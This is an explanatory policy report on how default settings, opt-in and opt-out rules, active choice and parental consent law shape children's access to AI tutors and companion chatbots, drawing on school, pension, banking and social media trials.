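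Many of the silent parents may not answer texts from schools. When the researchers first sent 264 parents an unrelated text about enrolment paperwork, only 58 (22%) replied. A parent's silence is therefore not proof of a considered refusal or of consent.

### What officials expected

Education officials expected the default to matter much less than it did. Bergman and colleagues surveyed 130 superintendents, principals and other school staff who were attending courses at Harvard. On average, respondents overestimated enrolment by about 40 percentage points for both kinds of opt-in and underestimated it by 29 points for automatic enrolment. They expected roughly two in five parents to sign up through the website, but four out of 526 did.

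They also expected the choice of default to hardly affect results, predicting that grade point averages would rise by 0.05 with sign-up through the website and 0.07 with automatic enrolment. They were right about automatic enrolment, but grades in the website group barely changed. After seeing the real enrolment figures, they were willing to pay $2.73 per pupil for the service with automatic enrolment and $1.12 with the website. Yet 79% of those whose districts already had such a service enrolled parents by opt-in.

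If officials make the same mistakes about AI, they will misjudge both defaults. A district that chooses opt-in to offer a tutor cautiously may expect nearly half its families to accept, but in effect withhold the tutor from almost all of them. A district that chooses opt-out may expect a third of parents to object, and so assume that those who don't object approve.

### A second trial, with new mothers

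*The Impact of Default Options for Parent Participation* (Gennetian, Coskun and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap in New York for Talk to Your Baby, a free city programme of texts encouraging parents to talk, read and sing to their children. Between 2016 and 2018, health workers visiting new mothers in the Bronx and Harlem asked them to join a study. Those who agreed drew a wooden token from a bag, which decided their group.

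The researchers enrolled 213 mothers automatically and told them by text that they could leave by replying STOP. After 26 weeks, 88.7% were still enrolled. The other 192 mothers got a leaflet with a number to text if they wanted to join, and two of them (1%) did.

Some of this gap may come from the leaflet, because a new mother can more easily lose a piece of paper in a packet about vaccinations and local services than miss a text. All three groups in Washington got a text. The two trials' rates for automatic enrolment can be compared, but the 1% in New York is closer to the rate for Washington's website group than to the rate for parents who could reply START.

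Income made no clear difference. Among mothers who received WIC, a federal food programme for low-income women and young children, 87.5% stayed enrolled, compared with 92.5% of the others. Only 24 mothers left and two joined, so the trial could have missed a real difference, as Gennetian and colleagues acknowledge. Two opt-ins are also too few to test the suggestion from Washington that opt-in favours more engaged families.

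### What changes when the service is a chatbot

Parents in both trials did not have to do anything to receive the texts, but a chatbot cannot tutor a child until the child opens it. DellaVigna and Linos give the similar example of a clinic that books flu-jab appointments for its patients. Vaccination is still not the default there, because a patient who does nothing stays unvaccinated. Similarly, a district can give children access to a tutor by default, but a child who does nothing will not study with it.

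*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, draws a related distinction between choices people make once and behaviour they have to repeat. It predicts that nudges will work for one-time choices and often fail for repeated behaviour, though no one has tested this. Turning on a tutor is a one-time choice, but studying with it is repeated behaviour, and pupils often make little use of the tutoring software they are given.

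The Washington trial offers some hope that a default can lead to repeated effort. The texts could not raise a pupil's grades unless someone acted on them, and presumably some parents did so for months. But the service prompted parents every time their child missed a class or an assignment. An AI tutor is most like that service when a teacher sets work on it each week, and much less like it when the school switches on an account and never mentions it again.

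Children may need less prompting to use a chatbot for company than for study, since many already do so without encouragement from a school. If a district turns on a general-purpose chatbot by default, enrolment will be the same for both purposes, but use could rise more for conversation than for study. Neither trial could test this, because the texts had only one use.

Parents also have more reason to refuse a chatbot than a text about missing homework, which can annoy them but is unlikely to harm their child. Bergman and colleagues suggest that parents may be reluctant to opt out of such texts because they see doing so as a reflection on what kind of parent they are. With AI, a parent might well feel that opting out was the responsible choice. The parents suing Google and those who campaigned for New York's moratorium do not take a vendor's default as good advice.

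Opt-out enrolment for AI will therefore probably be lower than 95%, but only widespread opposition would bring it down to half. If 22% of parents replied to a school's text and all of them opted out, 78% would still be enrolled. Parents who feel strongly may be more likely to reply, and a public controversy could change the figure quickly. Still, the average default effect of 27 points is probably too low an estimate for a school's message to busy parents, since the gap in Washington between opt-out and the easier form of opt-in was three times as large.

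Opt-in enrolment for AI companions and tutors could be higher or lower than the 11% in Washington. Pupils there had little reason to ask their parents to sign up for texts about missing homework. A child who wants a chatbot may bring the form home and keep asking, which would raise enrolment. But formal consent, such as COPPA requires for children under 13, can take much more effort than replying START. Nelson needed more than an hour to set up Google's permission for an imaginary 10-year-old. That procedure is more like signing up on the Washington website, where almost no one enrolled.

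Under an opt-out rule, a chatbot would be available to children whose parents the school can't reach, and those parents would never see the message offering a way out. The trials did not have this problem. In Washington, the third of parents who had no working mobile number got no texts under any default. Only 93 of the 2,705 families in the opt-out group left the service. If it had been a chatbot, about 97% of pupils would have had access, and the school would have had no working number for the parents of about a third of them.

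A district can avoid this by applying opt-out only where it has a working phone number for a parent, and keeping access off for other pupils until it reaches their parents. With Washington's figures, that rule would enrol 63% of pupils instead of 97%.

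## When a default lasts and when it is overridden

Companies' incentives and children's own wishes can undo a default that inertia would otherwise keep in place. No company stood to gain by persuading parents in Washington to opt out of the school's texts. With chatbots, a company may earn more when families turn on a service that is off by default, and some children will want it enough to look for a way around the default.

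### What keeps people at a default

Defaults last when people don't much mind which option they have, when switching takes effort, and when nobody profits from switching them. Workplace pensions meet all three conditions. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a survey of American employees who had stayed with their retirement plan's default. About 38% said they had never got round to choosing, 28% that they lacked information, 20% that they thought their employer had endorsed the default, and 19% that they hadn't known they could change it. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when more workers join, so they have no reason to encourage them to opt out.

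The default itself does little once these supports are gone. In one experiment that Willis describes, the default had little or no effect on what people chose. Changing the marked option was free and obvious, people had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read the default as advice. Defaults can also have little effect when people have strong preferences. When researchers put part of some low-income taxpayers' refunds into savings by default, those taxpayers saved no more than others who had to opt in, probably because most had already planned how to spend the money.

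### The overdraft rule of 2010

Willis's main example is an American rule about bank overdrafts, which regulators modelled on automatic pension enrolment. Banks had been letting customers overdraw with a debit card and charging them a fee. In 2006 the median debit-card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, that was an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

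From 2010 a bank could not charge for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off debit-card purchases unless the customer had opted in. (Willis calls this "opting out", because the customer leaves the default.) Regulators expected banks to resist, so the rule included safeguards. The customer had to actively agree, for example by ticking a box. The bank had to explain the fees in a separate notice, confirm the decision afterwards, and offer the same account terms to customers who did not opt in. Banks could still charge these customers when a cheque or regular payment overdrew the account.

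Banks made opting in very easy. They sent stamped reply cards, put a consent button on cash machines and stationed staff beside the machines to persuade customers. They telephoned customers who had often overdrawn. They required new customers to tick yes or no before opening an account, which the rule allowed, so neither choice took less effort. Because banks could start asking before the rule took effect, they could also present the new default as a loss. One advertisement read "Don't Lose Your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection".

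Keeping the default became tiresome because declining one offer did not stop the next. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to end the marketing. Many had also misunderstood the choice. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule didn't affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined card payments. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call this uninformed opt-out, and argue that people can be more likely to leave a default when the choice is hard to understand.

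The default held for most accounts at a group of large banks, where only 15% had opted in by the end of 2010, according to figures that Willis takes from the federal consumer-finance regulator, CFPB (2013). But among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the people regulators had most wanted to protect, 45% had opted in, and 66% had done so at the banks that recruited most successfully. By 2012 some of the large banks were signing up more than half of their new accounts.

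In a 2012 survey, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee, and over half of those who had paid a fee of the kind the rule covered did not believe they had opted in. The heavy users may still have wanted the service, and Willis acknowledges that how people reach a decision cannot show whether it is good for them. CFPB's *Frequent Overdrafters* (2017) repeats an earlier finding that opted-in accounts were three times as likely to have more than ten overdrafts a year, but this cannot show that opting in caused the overdrafts, because banks had pursued the customers who already overdrew most.

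Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when people find the choice confusing and have no settled preference, and a firm has a strong motive to oppose the default and can reach them as they decide. Confusion and weak preferences help a default last when nobody opposes it, but they make it easier for an opposing firm to get people to give it up.

A similar rule required credit card issuers to get consent before charging customers for exceeding their credit limit, but other regulations in effect capped those charges at $35 a month. Most issuers decided that the income was not worth a campaign to persuade customers to opt in, and left the default in place.

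### What this predicts for tutors and companions

An "off" default should be overridden less often for AI tutors than for AI companions. Suppose both stay off until a parent agrees. A pupil who doesn't care about having a tutor won't ask for one, and a parent who isn't asked has little reason to look for the consent form. A teenager who wants a companion will ask, perhaps repeatedly, and if refused may try another company's product, a friend's phone, or an account with a false age. No known study has tested this prediction by changing the default for either kind of chatbot.

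A tutor's maker usually reaches families through a school, which can decide what messages parents receive. But the company behind a companion app can contact the teenager directly on a personal phone and advertise there every day. If only a parent can turn the app on, the company doesn't need the parent's number, because a keen child will try to persuade them.

The overdraft figures suggest how misleading the overall enrolment rate could then be. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers for whom companions are off by default, 120 want one for emotional support, matching the 12% that McClain and colleagues found using chatbots this way. If half of those 120 and one in twenty of the others get access anyway, the total is 104. A report to legislators could truthfully state that the default had held for about 90% of teenagers, even though it had failed for half of those who most wanted a companion.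 The two access rates are invented, but a similar pattern will appear whenever keen users leave a default far more often than others do.

An "off" default could still reduce companion use a good deal. In CSBA's figures, far more teenagers use companions occasionally than daily, which suggests that many are only mildly interested. Some of them might never start if they needed a parent's permission. The default would then mainly affect casual users, who are probably at less risk than teenagers who depend on the chatbot. Confirming that difference in risk would require evidence about harm.

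The prediction for tutors is also less certain than it seems. Indifferent pupils leave a tutor off only while nobody is promoting it, and technology companies want schools as customers. If a vendor can show every pupil a "Try your AI tutor" button, or email parents before each exam, indifferent families may be the easiest to recruit. Google's bundling of Search with AI also puts pressure on schools, because those that keep the new default are at a disadvantage. The overdraft rule tried to prevent this by requiring equal terms for customers who kept the default, but Willis found that banks offered perks to those who left it.

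A legislature that wants companions to stay off for minors therefore needs to consider what the company gains from each child who switches one on. If the credit-card example carries over, limiting that gain would protect the default better than a longer consent form. The legislature could, for instance, ban advertising to minors or charges for extra chat time. A school's contract with a tutor's vendor can likewise forbid marketing to pupils or parents.

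### Protections that are on by default

Companies also choose the defaults for protections, and a protection that reduces use can cost them money. Instagram introduced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, in 2021 and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, in 2023. Teenagers had to turn both on. Take-up was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to internal documents shown at a trial in August 2026 and reported in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. Michigan Public (2026) also reports the 1.8% figure, from a document admitted in evidence.

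Meta, which owns Instagram, had published a much more flattering number in 2021, when it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Few teenagers had set them, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted in court that the company had not disclosed how few. To interpret a vendor's figure for "retention" or "satisfaction", readers likewise need to know how many people it covers and how they were selected.

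George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that his team had asked for a safety feature to be turned on automatically for younger teenagers and was refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use the product (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Ortutay reports that the feature was Take a Break, while SBS says the refusal covered Quiet Mode. Meta later turned these features on by default in Teen Accounts, a restricted version of Instagram for under-18s launched in 2024, a year after 29 states had sued. The trial ended without a verdict. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) report in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that the company agreed to settle and to add child-safety measures.

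The best available figure for how long a protective default lasts among teenagers comes from Meta's Teen Accounts. In October 2025, Meta began moving these accounts to a content setting inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over, starting in four countries. In June 2026, Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) stated that nine out of ten had stayed in that setting. But teenagers need a parent's permission to choose the looser setting, so the figure reflects the combined effect of the default and the permission requirement. It also comes from Meta alone and can cover only users whom Instagram treats as teenagers, so a 15-year-old whose account has an adult's birth date would not count as having left.

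At launch, parents decided whether under-16s could loosen the protections, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), and locks of this kind have since spread. Similarly, if a companion chatbot company itself enforces a restriction and requires a parent to lift it, most of the teenagers it recognises may well stay restricted. But the company can undo this by repeatedly asking parents to lift the restriction, as the banks did.

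A default setting can stay on without protecting teenagers well. Alice, a testing firm hired by Meta, found that accounts in the default setting saw 68% less mature content than teenage accounts on a leading competitor, but that comparison doesn't show how much they still saw. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) argued that Instagram was failing to protect minors, and TIME covered a critical report that found harmful content and unwanted messages on Teen Accounts. A Meta spokesperson replied that hundreds of millions of teenagers were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact. Neither side's tests show how many teenagers would keep the protections if they could remove them.

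ChatGPT now has a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of the reminder's effect, because many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway.

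### Controls that parents have to turn on

Parents rarely turn on the supervision tools in their children's apps. The Hill reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and on Snapchat had parents who used the tools, according to figures the companies gave after a US Senate hearing in January 2024. For Instagram, Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers had supervision on by the end of 2022. That figure came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, could not recall in court whether Meta had ever disclosed a figure.

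| Setting | What happens if nobody acts | Share using it | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's 13+ content setting | On; a parent must agree to loosen it | About 90% | Meta's announcement, June 2026 |
| Instagram's Quiet Mode, before Teen Accounts | Off | 8.7% | Internal Meta document shown in court |
| Instagram's Take a Break, before Teen Accounts | Off | 1.8% | Internal Meta document shown in court |
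| Instagram's parental supervision | Off | Under 10%, end of 2022 | Unnamed people, in the Washington Post |
| Snapchat's and Discord's parental tools | Off | Under 1% each | Company data, after the 2024 Senate hearing |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | Off until a parent and teenager link accounts | No known public figure | None |

Surveys about device-wide controls give much higher numbers. *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds*, from the Family Online Safety Institute, reports that 51% of parents used controls on tablets and 47% on smartphones. Parents reported their own use, and one control on a phone can cover every app, whereas supervision inside apps has to be set up for each one. Fortune (2025) notes that TikTok partly funded the survey, though the institute said the company had not influenced it.

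Inertia only partly explains low take-up. When Ipsos (2023) asked parents who did not use parental controls why not, 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% were unaware of the tools and 13% thought them ineffective. Better publicity might persuade some of the 29%, but it would not persuade parents who had considered supervision and decided against it. The institute's survey also found that parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to have controls. If the same is true of chatbots, the children who are supervised will tend to be those who already spend less time online.

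Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can block certain hours or make new chats open in Study Mode. A possible sign of self-harm can also trigger an alert. The teenager can unlink the account, but the parent is notified, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could also make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic while parental controls were active, which parents who linked accounts to prevent companion-like use may not expect.

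Parents who link their account to a teenager's may still not receive the alerts they expect. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI objected that linking can take hours to take effect and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The dispute is unresolved, but a parent who links an account during a crisis cannot count on an alert that evening.

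A protection that depends on parents finding and setting up a tool inside an app will probably reach only a small minority of children. If a law requires companies to offer parental controls but allows them to be off by default, take-up will probably be closer to Snapchat's than to the 47% for smartphones.

### Whether telling people weakens a default

A school or company can disclose a default without weakening it much. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which sets out the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default already selected. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand and told others afterwards, letting them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups' choices.

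Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, likewise found that disclosure did not remove the effect of defaults on consumers' choices. Asking people to spell out their preferences did more to weaken it. This fits an explanation Willis discusses, in which people think of reasons for the default first and then come up with fewer for the alternative. On that explanation, disclosure leaves the effect in place because it doesn't supply the missing reasons.

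No one in these experiments was selling either option. The overdraft rule also required disclosure, but its separate notice drew attention to a choice that banks were already campaigning to influence. A district can therefore tell parents plainly that a tutor is on or a companion is off, and why, without expecting many to switch as a result. If the vendor writes the letter to parents, the district should expect more of them to follow the vendor's advice.

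## Requiring parents or schools to make a choice

Under both opt-in and opt-out rules, a default applies when parents never reply. Active choice is an attempt to get a yes or no from every parent. The main test of this approach was at an American employer that used it unintentionally. No known study has tested it with parents deciding about a chatbot.

### A pension form that employees had to return

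Until November 1997, a large financial-services company required new full-time employees to state on a form, within 30 days of starting work, whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. It then moved enrolment to the telephone for convenience, and new employees joined only if they rang. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of those who had to return the form had enrolled, compared with 41% of those who had to ring to join.

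The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more of the later recruits phoned in. That group took 30 months to reach 69%, so the form mainly brought forward decisions that many employees would have made anyway. A similar delay in getting a useful tutor would harm a pupil more, because 30 months is most of middle school.

Employees were not randomly assigned to the two systems, and Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of using paper forms. But other changes to the plan in 1997 made joining more attractive, which should have narrowed the gap in enrolment. The deadline does not seem to have made employees choose carelessly. On average, they chose savings rates close to those that similar employees had reached after 30 months under the telephone system.

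Carroll and colleagues also modelled the two rules and found that active choice works best when people want different things and tend to put decisions off, while a default works best when people know less about what is good for them than whoever sets it. Parents fit both descriptions, since they disagree about AI and many know little about the products. For pensions, Carroll and colleagues would ask employees how much they want to save but set a default for how the money is invested. A school could likewise ask parents whether they want their child to have a chatbot, and let the vendor and the district decide how it should respond to talk of self-harm.

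### How many say yes when nothing is preselected

Active choice usually produces a result between the two defaults. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) cites three other firms where over 85% of employees were in the pension plan under automatic enrolment. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has run similar comparisons on mock social media platforms. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that asked 3,500 adults to choose between all content and a feed with less sensitive content. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) adds the result of preselecting that feed. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) reports a trial with children.

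| Share who ended up with | Other option preselected | Nothing preselected | This option preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workplace pension | 41% | 69% | Over 85% (other firms) |
| A feed with less sensitive content (adults) | 15% | 24% | 42% |
| A feed without harmful recommendations (children) | Not tested | 51–54% | 69% |

Requiring people to choose produced results closer to those of automatic enrolment for pensions, and closer to those of the unrestricted default for adults' feeds. A district therefore cannot predict the effect of requiring a choice by taking the midpoint of its opt-in and opt-out forecasts.

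These trials measured what people chose, but not whether it was what they wanted. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, commissioned three experiments to test this, with about 2,000 adults in each. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2021), participants picked the fictional person they most resembled and tried to adjust a mock phone, web browser or social network to suit that person. Compared with ordinary menus, which had options preselected, simpler designs with nothing preselected raised the share of correct settings by 13 to 21 percentage points on the phone and about 35 in the browser.

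On the social network, the new designs did not improve accuracy, but participants felt more in control. Parents' reports of feeling in control of a chatbot would therefore be poor evidence that its settings match their wishes. The successful designs were also simpler than the menus they replaced, so their success cannot be attributed to active choice alone.

### Parents who never answer

At the pension company, 5% of new employees never returned the form. The company treated their silence as a no, but did not publicise that it would. Every active-choice scheme needs such a fallback, which is the default for people who don't answer.

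Few schools could expect to get 95% of forms back. The pension form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and the human resources department reminded people who had not returned it. When the Washington researchers texted parents about enrolment paperwork, 22% replied.

Suppose a district sends out 1,000 forms about a chatbot and gets 600 back, 70% of them marked yes. The second row shows the same district with the pension company's return rate.

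| Forms returned | Yes | No | No answer | Access if silence means no | Access if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 420 | 180 | 400 | 420 | 820 |
| 950 | 665 | 285 | 50 | 665 | 715 |

With 600 forms returned, the fallback applies to the 400 pupils whose forms are missing, almost as many as the pupils whose parents said yes. Following up on missing forms leaves fewer pupils under the fallback, whichever one the district has chosen.

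If the 400 families who did not reply would also have split 70 to 30, an "off" fallback withholds the chatbot from 280 pupils whose parents would have agreed, and an "on" fallback gives it to 120 whose parents would have refused. "On" is then the better fallback unless wrongly giving a pupil access does more than 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it (280 divided by 120). A district might accept an "on" fallback for a tutor that only discusses fractions, but it would be much harder to defend for a companion. The 2.3 is only a rough guide, because families who do not reply may differ from those who do.

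Administrators can also be required to make a choice. Instead of the opt-in rule it plans for 2027, Google could require them to select "on" or "off" for each age group before they finish their yearly account set-up. Google could then distinguish districts that had refused a feature from those that had never heard of it, which it could not do in August. Ohio has a looser requirement. Every district must adopt an AI policy, but it can do so without deciding about any particular product.

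### What the law counts as consent

For children under 13 using a consumer product, American law already treats a parent's silence as a refusal. COPPA's current regulations, in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), cover services directed at children and companies that know they are collecting a child's data. With some exceptions, they must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data. If consent does not come within a reasonable time, they must delete the contact details they gathered to request it. COPPA governs data rather than access, but a chatbot with user accounts can hardly run without collecting any data.

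"Verifiable" means the method must be reasonably likely to show that the person agreeing is the parent. The company can, for example, ask for a signed form, take a card payment that notifies the cardholder, speak to the parent by phone or video, or check a government identity document. It must ask for separate consent before disclosing the child's information to third parties, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to the definition of personal information. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

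A school can sometimes consent in the parents' place. When the FTC first issued the rule in 1999, it said that schools could act as the parent's agent, partly in response to fears that one or two missing consents would disrupt a whole class. According to Law360's *Schools Can Give COPPA Consent For Kids Amid Pandemic*, an FTC lawyer restated during the pandemic that the company may use the information only for an educational purpose the school has authorised, and for no other commercial purpose. Taft's *Simplifying Classroom Consent*, a law firm's guide, adds that the company must still give the school every notice a parent would get.

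Schools' power to consent for parents rests on FTC guidance. Trainor, interviewed by Education Week, said the FTC had allowed it "not based on law or regulation, but as a practical reality". The FTC proposed writing it into the rule in 2024, but held off in 2025 because the Education Department was planning changes to its own rules on pupil records. Districts that consent for parents therefore rely on a policy the FTC could revise. They should be especially careful with general-purpose chatbots, since it is hard to see how a late-night conversation about loneliness serves a purpose the school authorised.

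As a result, the same 12-year-old can face opposite defaults at home and at school. The chatbot stays off at home if a parent ignores the company's email, but it can be on at school without anyone asking the parent, because the school has made the choice instead.

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13. A Senate bill, S. 4407, would require consent for teenagers as well. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in April 2026 as the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

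Under the bill, a chatbot company that knew a user was 13 to 17 would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before the teenager could create an account. It would also have to close existing teenage accounts that lacked consent, and disable an account if the parent later withdrew consent. Children under 13 would need a family account, through which a parent could limit time, switch off rewards and notifications, read every conversation and set how long the chatbot keeps what the child types. All these settings would default to their most protective level.

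Parents of teenagers could choose a family account or only give consent. If they only consented, the company would have to lock the limits on time, rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages at the protective default. The bill thus has two fallbacks: no account if parents never answer, and a restricted account if they consent but do nothing more. The second would matter a great deal if few parents use the settings, as the low take-up of Snapchat's and Discord's tools suggests.

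The bill exempts products limited to teaching a skill or subject, so it would cover AI companions but not most AI tutors. A general-purpose chatbot offered to schools as a tutor is harder to classify. Some states have passed their own chatbot laws.

### How many parents finish, and what they understand

There appears to be no public figure for how many parents complete verified consent for a chatbot, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Fewer than 1% of Washington parents signed up through a website, even though they did not have to prove their identity. An earlier report from the British project, also called *Active Online Choices*, cites a finding that under 5% of people who joined Facebook in February 2020 used its advertising preferences or privacy controls in their first 30 days. Driscoll and colleagues found more engagement among 21 parents whose children had used a chatbot, 11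 of whom had monitored or adjusted that use. But parents who volunteer for an interview about chatbots are probably more attentive than most.

A parent can complete a form without understanding it. In the trial by Shakhina and colleagues, one group of roughly 700 adults could click "Learn more" to find out what "sensitive content" meant, and five did. Of those given a short, skippable tutorial, 73% skipped it. Showing people the explanation directly did not improve their scores on a later test, in which participants correctly sorted about six of eight posts on average. But more people chose the restricted feed when examples appeared on the page (29%) than when they had to click to see them (24%).

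The Behavioural Insights Team warns that rules focused only on consent encourage companies to find the most efficient way of getting it. American banks did this with overdrafts. A legislature that wants informed consent could require companies to test whether parents who have agreed can say what they agreed to.

### One question or several

If parents can give only a single yes or no, a parent who wants homework help but no friendly chat must accept or refuse both. Some parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed preferred a complete ban because they couldn't see or control what the chatbot did. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that companies should link a minor's account to a parent's by default and let the parent choose, for example, to allow only a maths tutor. Four separate questions would cover the main differences.

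| Question | What a yes allows | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Homework help | Explanations, practice questions and feedback on school subjects | Whether the product can refuse other topics |
| Open conversation | Any permitted topic, including feelings and friendships | Who gets an alert if the child seems to be in danger |
| Memory | Use of earlier chats in later answers | How long the chatbot keeps them, and how to delete them |
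| Voice | Spoken conversation | Whether the company deletes recordings immediately after replying |

The British experiments give some support to both approaches. The browser design with three required on-or-off choices worked about as well as the one with four ready-made packages. On the phone, a single "Private" button helped people on average, but it did not change notifications. Most participants who had chosen the most privacy-conscious character got the notification setting wrong, many presumably because they assumed the button covered everything. A package therefore needs a label that lists the settings it doesn't cover.

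Parents may also be less likely to return a long form, though these experiments did not measure that. A reasonable compromise is to ask every parent about homework help and open conversation, and to ask about memory and voice only if the parent says yes. Separate questions are pointless if the product can't apply each answer separately. Schools could not limit Gemini to study help in 2026, so a form that offered that choice would have misled parents.

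Parents' wishes about oversight are simpler to collect than their wishes about content. Of the 24 parents interviewed, 20 wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Each parent tended to want the same kind of oversight whatever the child had typed, and parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. One question a year could capture these preferences. But the changes parents wanted in the chatbot's answers varied from one exchange to the next. Fourteen wanted it to ask what the child meant, for instance, and ten wanted it to refer the child to a parent or family rules. No form can cover every such change, so the vendor's defaults will govern most of them.

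Transcripts also reduce the child's privacy. Some parents expected to monitor less as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. The form should tell both parents and pupils who will see the conversations.

### Writing the form

A district that keeps the chatbot off without an answer might send this by text, with a paper copy for families it cannot reach by phone:

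> The school can turn on an AI chatbot that helps your child with homework. It can explain lessons and set practice questions, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Reply YES to turn it on or NO to leave it off. If you don't reply by 20 September, it will stay off. You can change your answer at any time.

The message names one benefit and one drawback, and doesn't call the product "safe" or "recommended". No wording is perfectly neutral. Showing examples had an effect in Shakhina's trial, for instance, so the district should test two versions on a small group of parents to see whether their answers differ.

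When parents or schools are required to choose, agreeing takes the same effort as refusing. A company seeking consent under COPPA cannot make the two equally easy, because parents have to prove who they are to agree but can refuse by doing nothing.

Parents should have to answer before pupils get the chatbot, because once pupils are used to it, some parents will say yes to avoid an argument. It should also help if schools send the question with the papers that parents must return at the start of the school year, as a similar step probably did at the pension company.

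Reminders should go only to parents who haven't answered. Banks wore down customers who had said no by repeating their offers. The reminder can mention that replying is quick. In Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users*, 23% of participants checked their settings after a prompt that stressed how easy the settings were to change, compared with 17% after one that promised a sense of control.

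The district should ask again when the product changes in a way that might change a parent's answer, such as adding memory or voice features. The boxes should be blank each time, because people rarely revise an answer that is already filled in. In Shakhina's trial, 87% of the adults who had chosen freely kept their setting when asked to review it, and those who had started with "all content" preselected were no more likely to change theirs.

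Renewal also needs a fallback for parents who don't reply. If the product is the same as last year, their earlier answer should carry over, because it is a fair guide to what they want now. If the product has changed materially, any new feature should stay off until they reply.

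## What pupils learn from AI tutors

An AI tutor that is on by default helps pupils only if they use it and learn from it. In most school trials so far, pupils learned more when the AI was designed to withhold answers and a teacher decided when they would use it. Pupils who could get answers from a chatbot produced better work while they had it, but did worse in exams taken without it. In the longest American trial, most pupils rarely asked their tutor anything.

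Researchers usually report the gains in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.3 to the 62nd. For comparison, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average gain from human tutoring at about 0.3.

### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, the pupils revised maths in four 90-minute sessions, with each class assigned to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but included advice from teachers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it guided pupils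 with hints instead of giving answers. Everyone then sat an exam without help.

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that these pupils often asked for the solution and copied it, but did not think they had learned less as a result. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice. Its hints prevented the harm to learning, but these pupils did only about as well as the textbook group on the exam.

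The 17% reduction in exam scores was only about five marks out of 100. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reanalyses the data, points out that pupils took the exam minutes after practising matching problems, so nobody knows whether they were still behind a month later. The pupils used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer one might explain maths better, but it would also give them more correct answers to copy.

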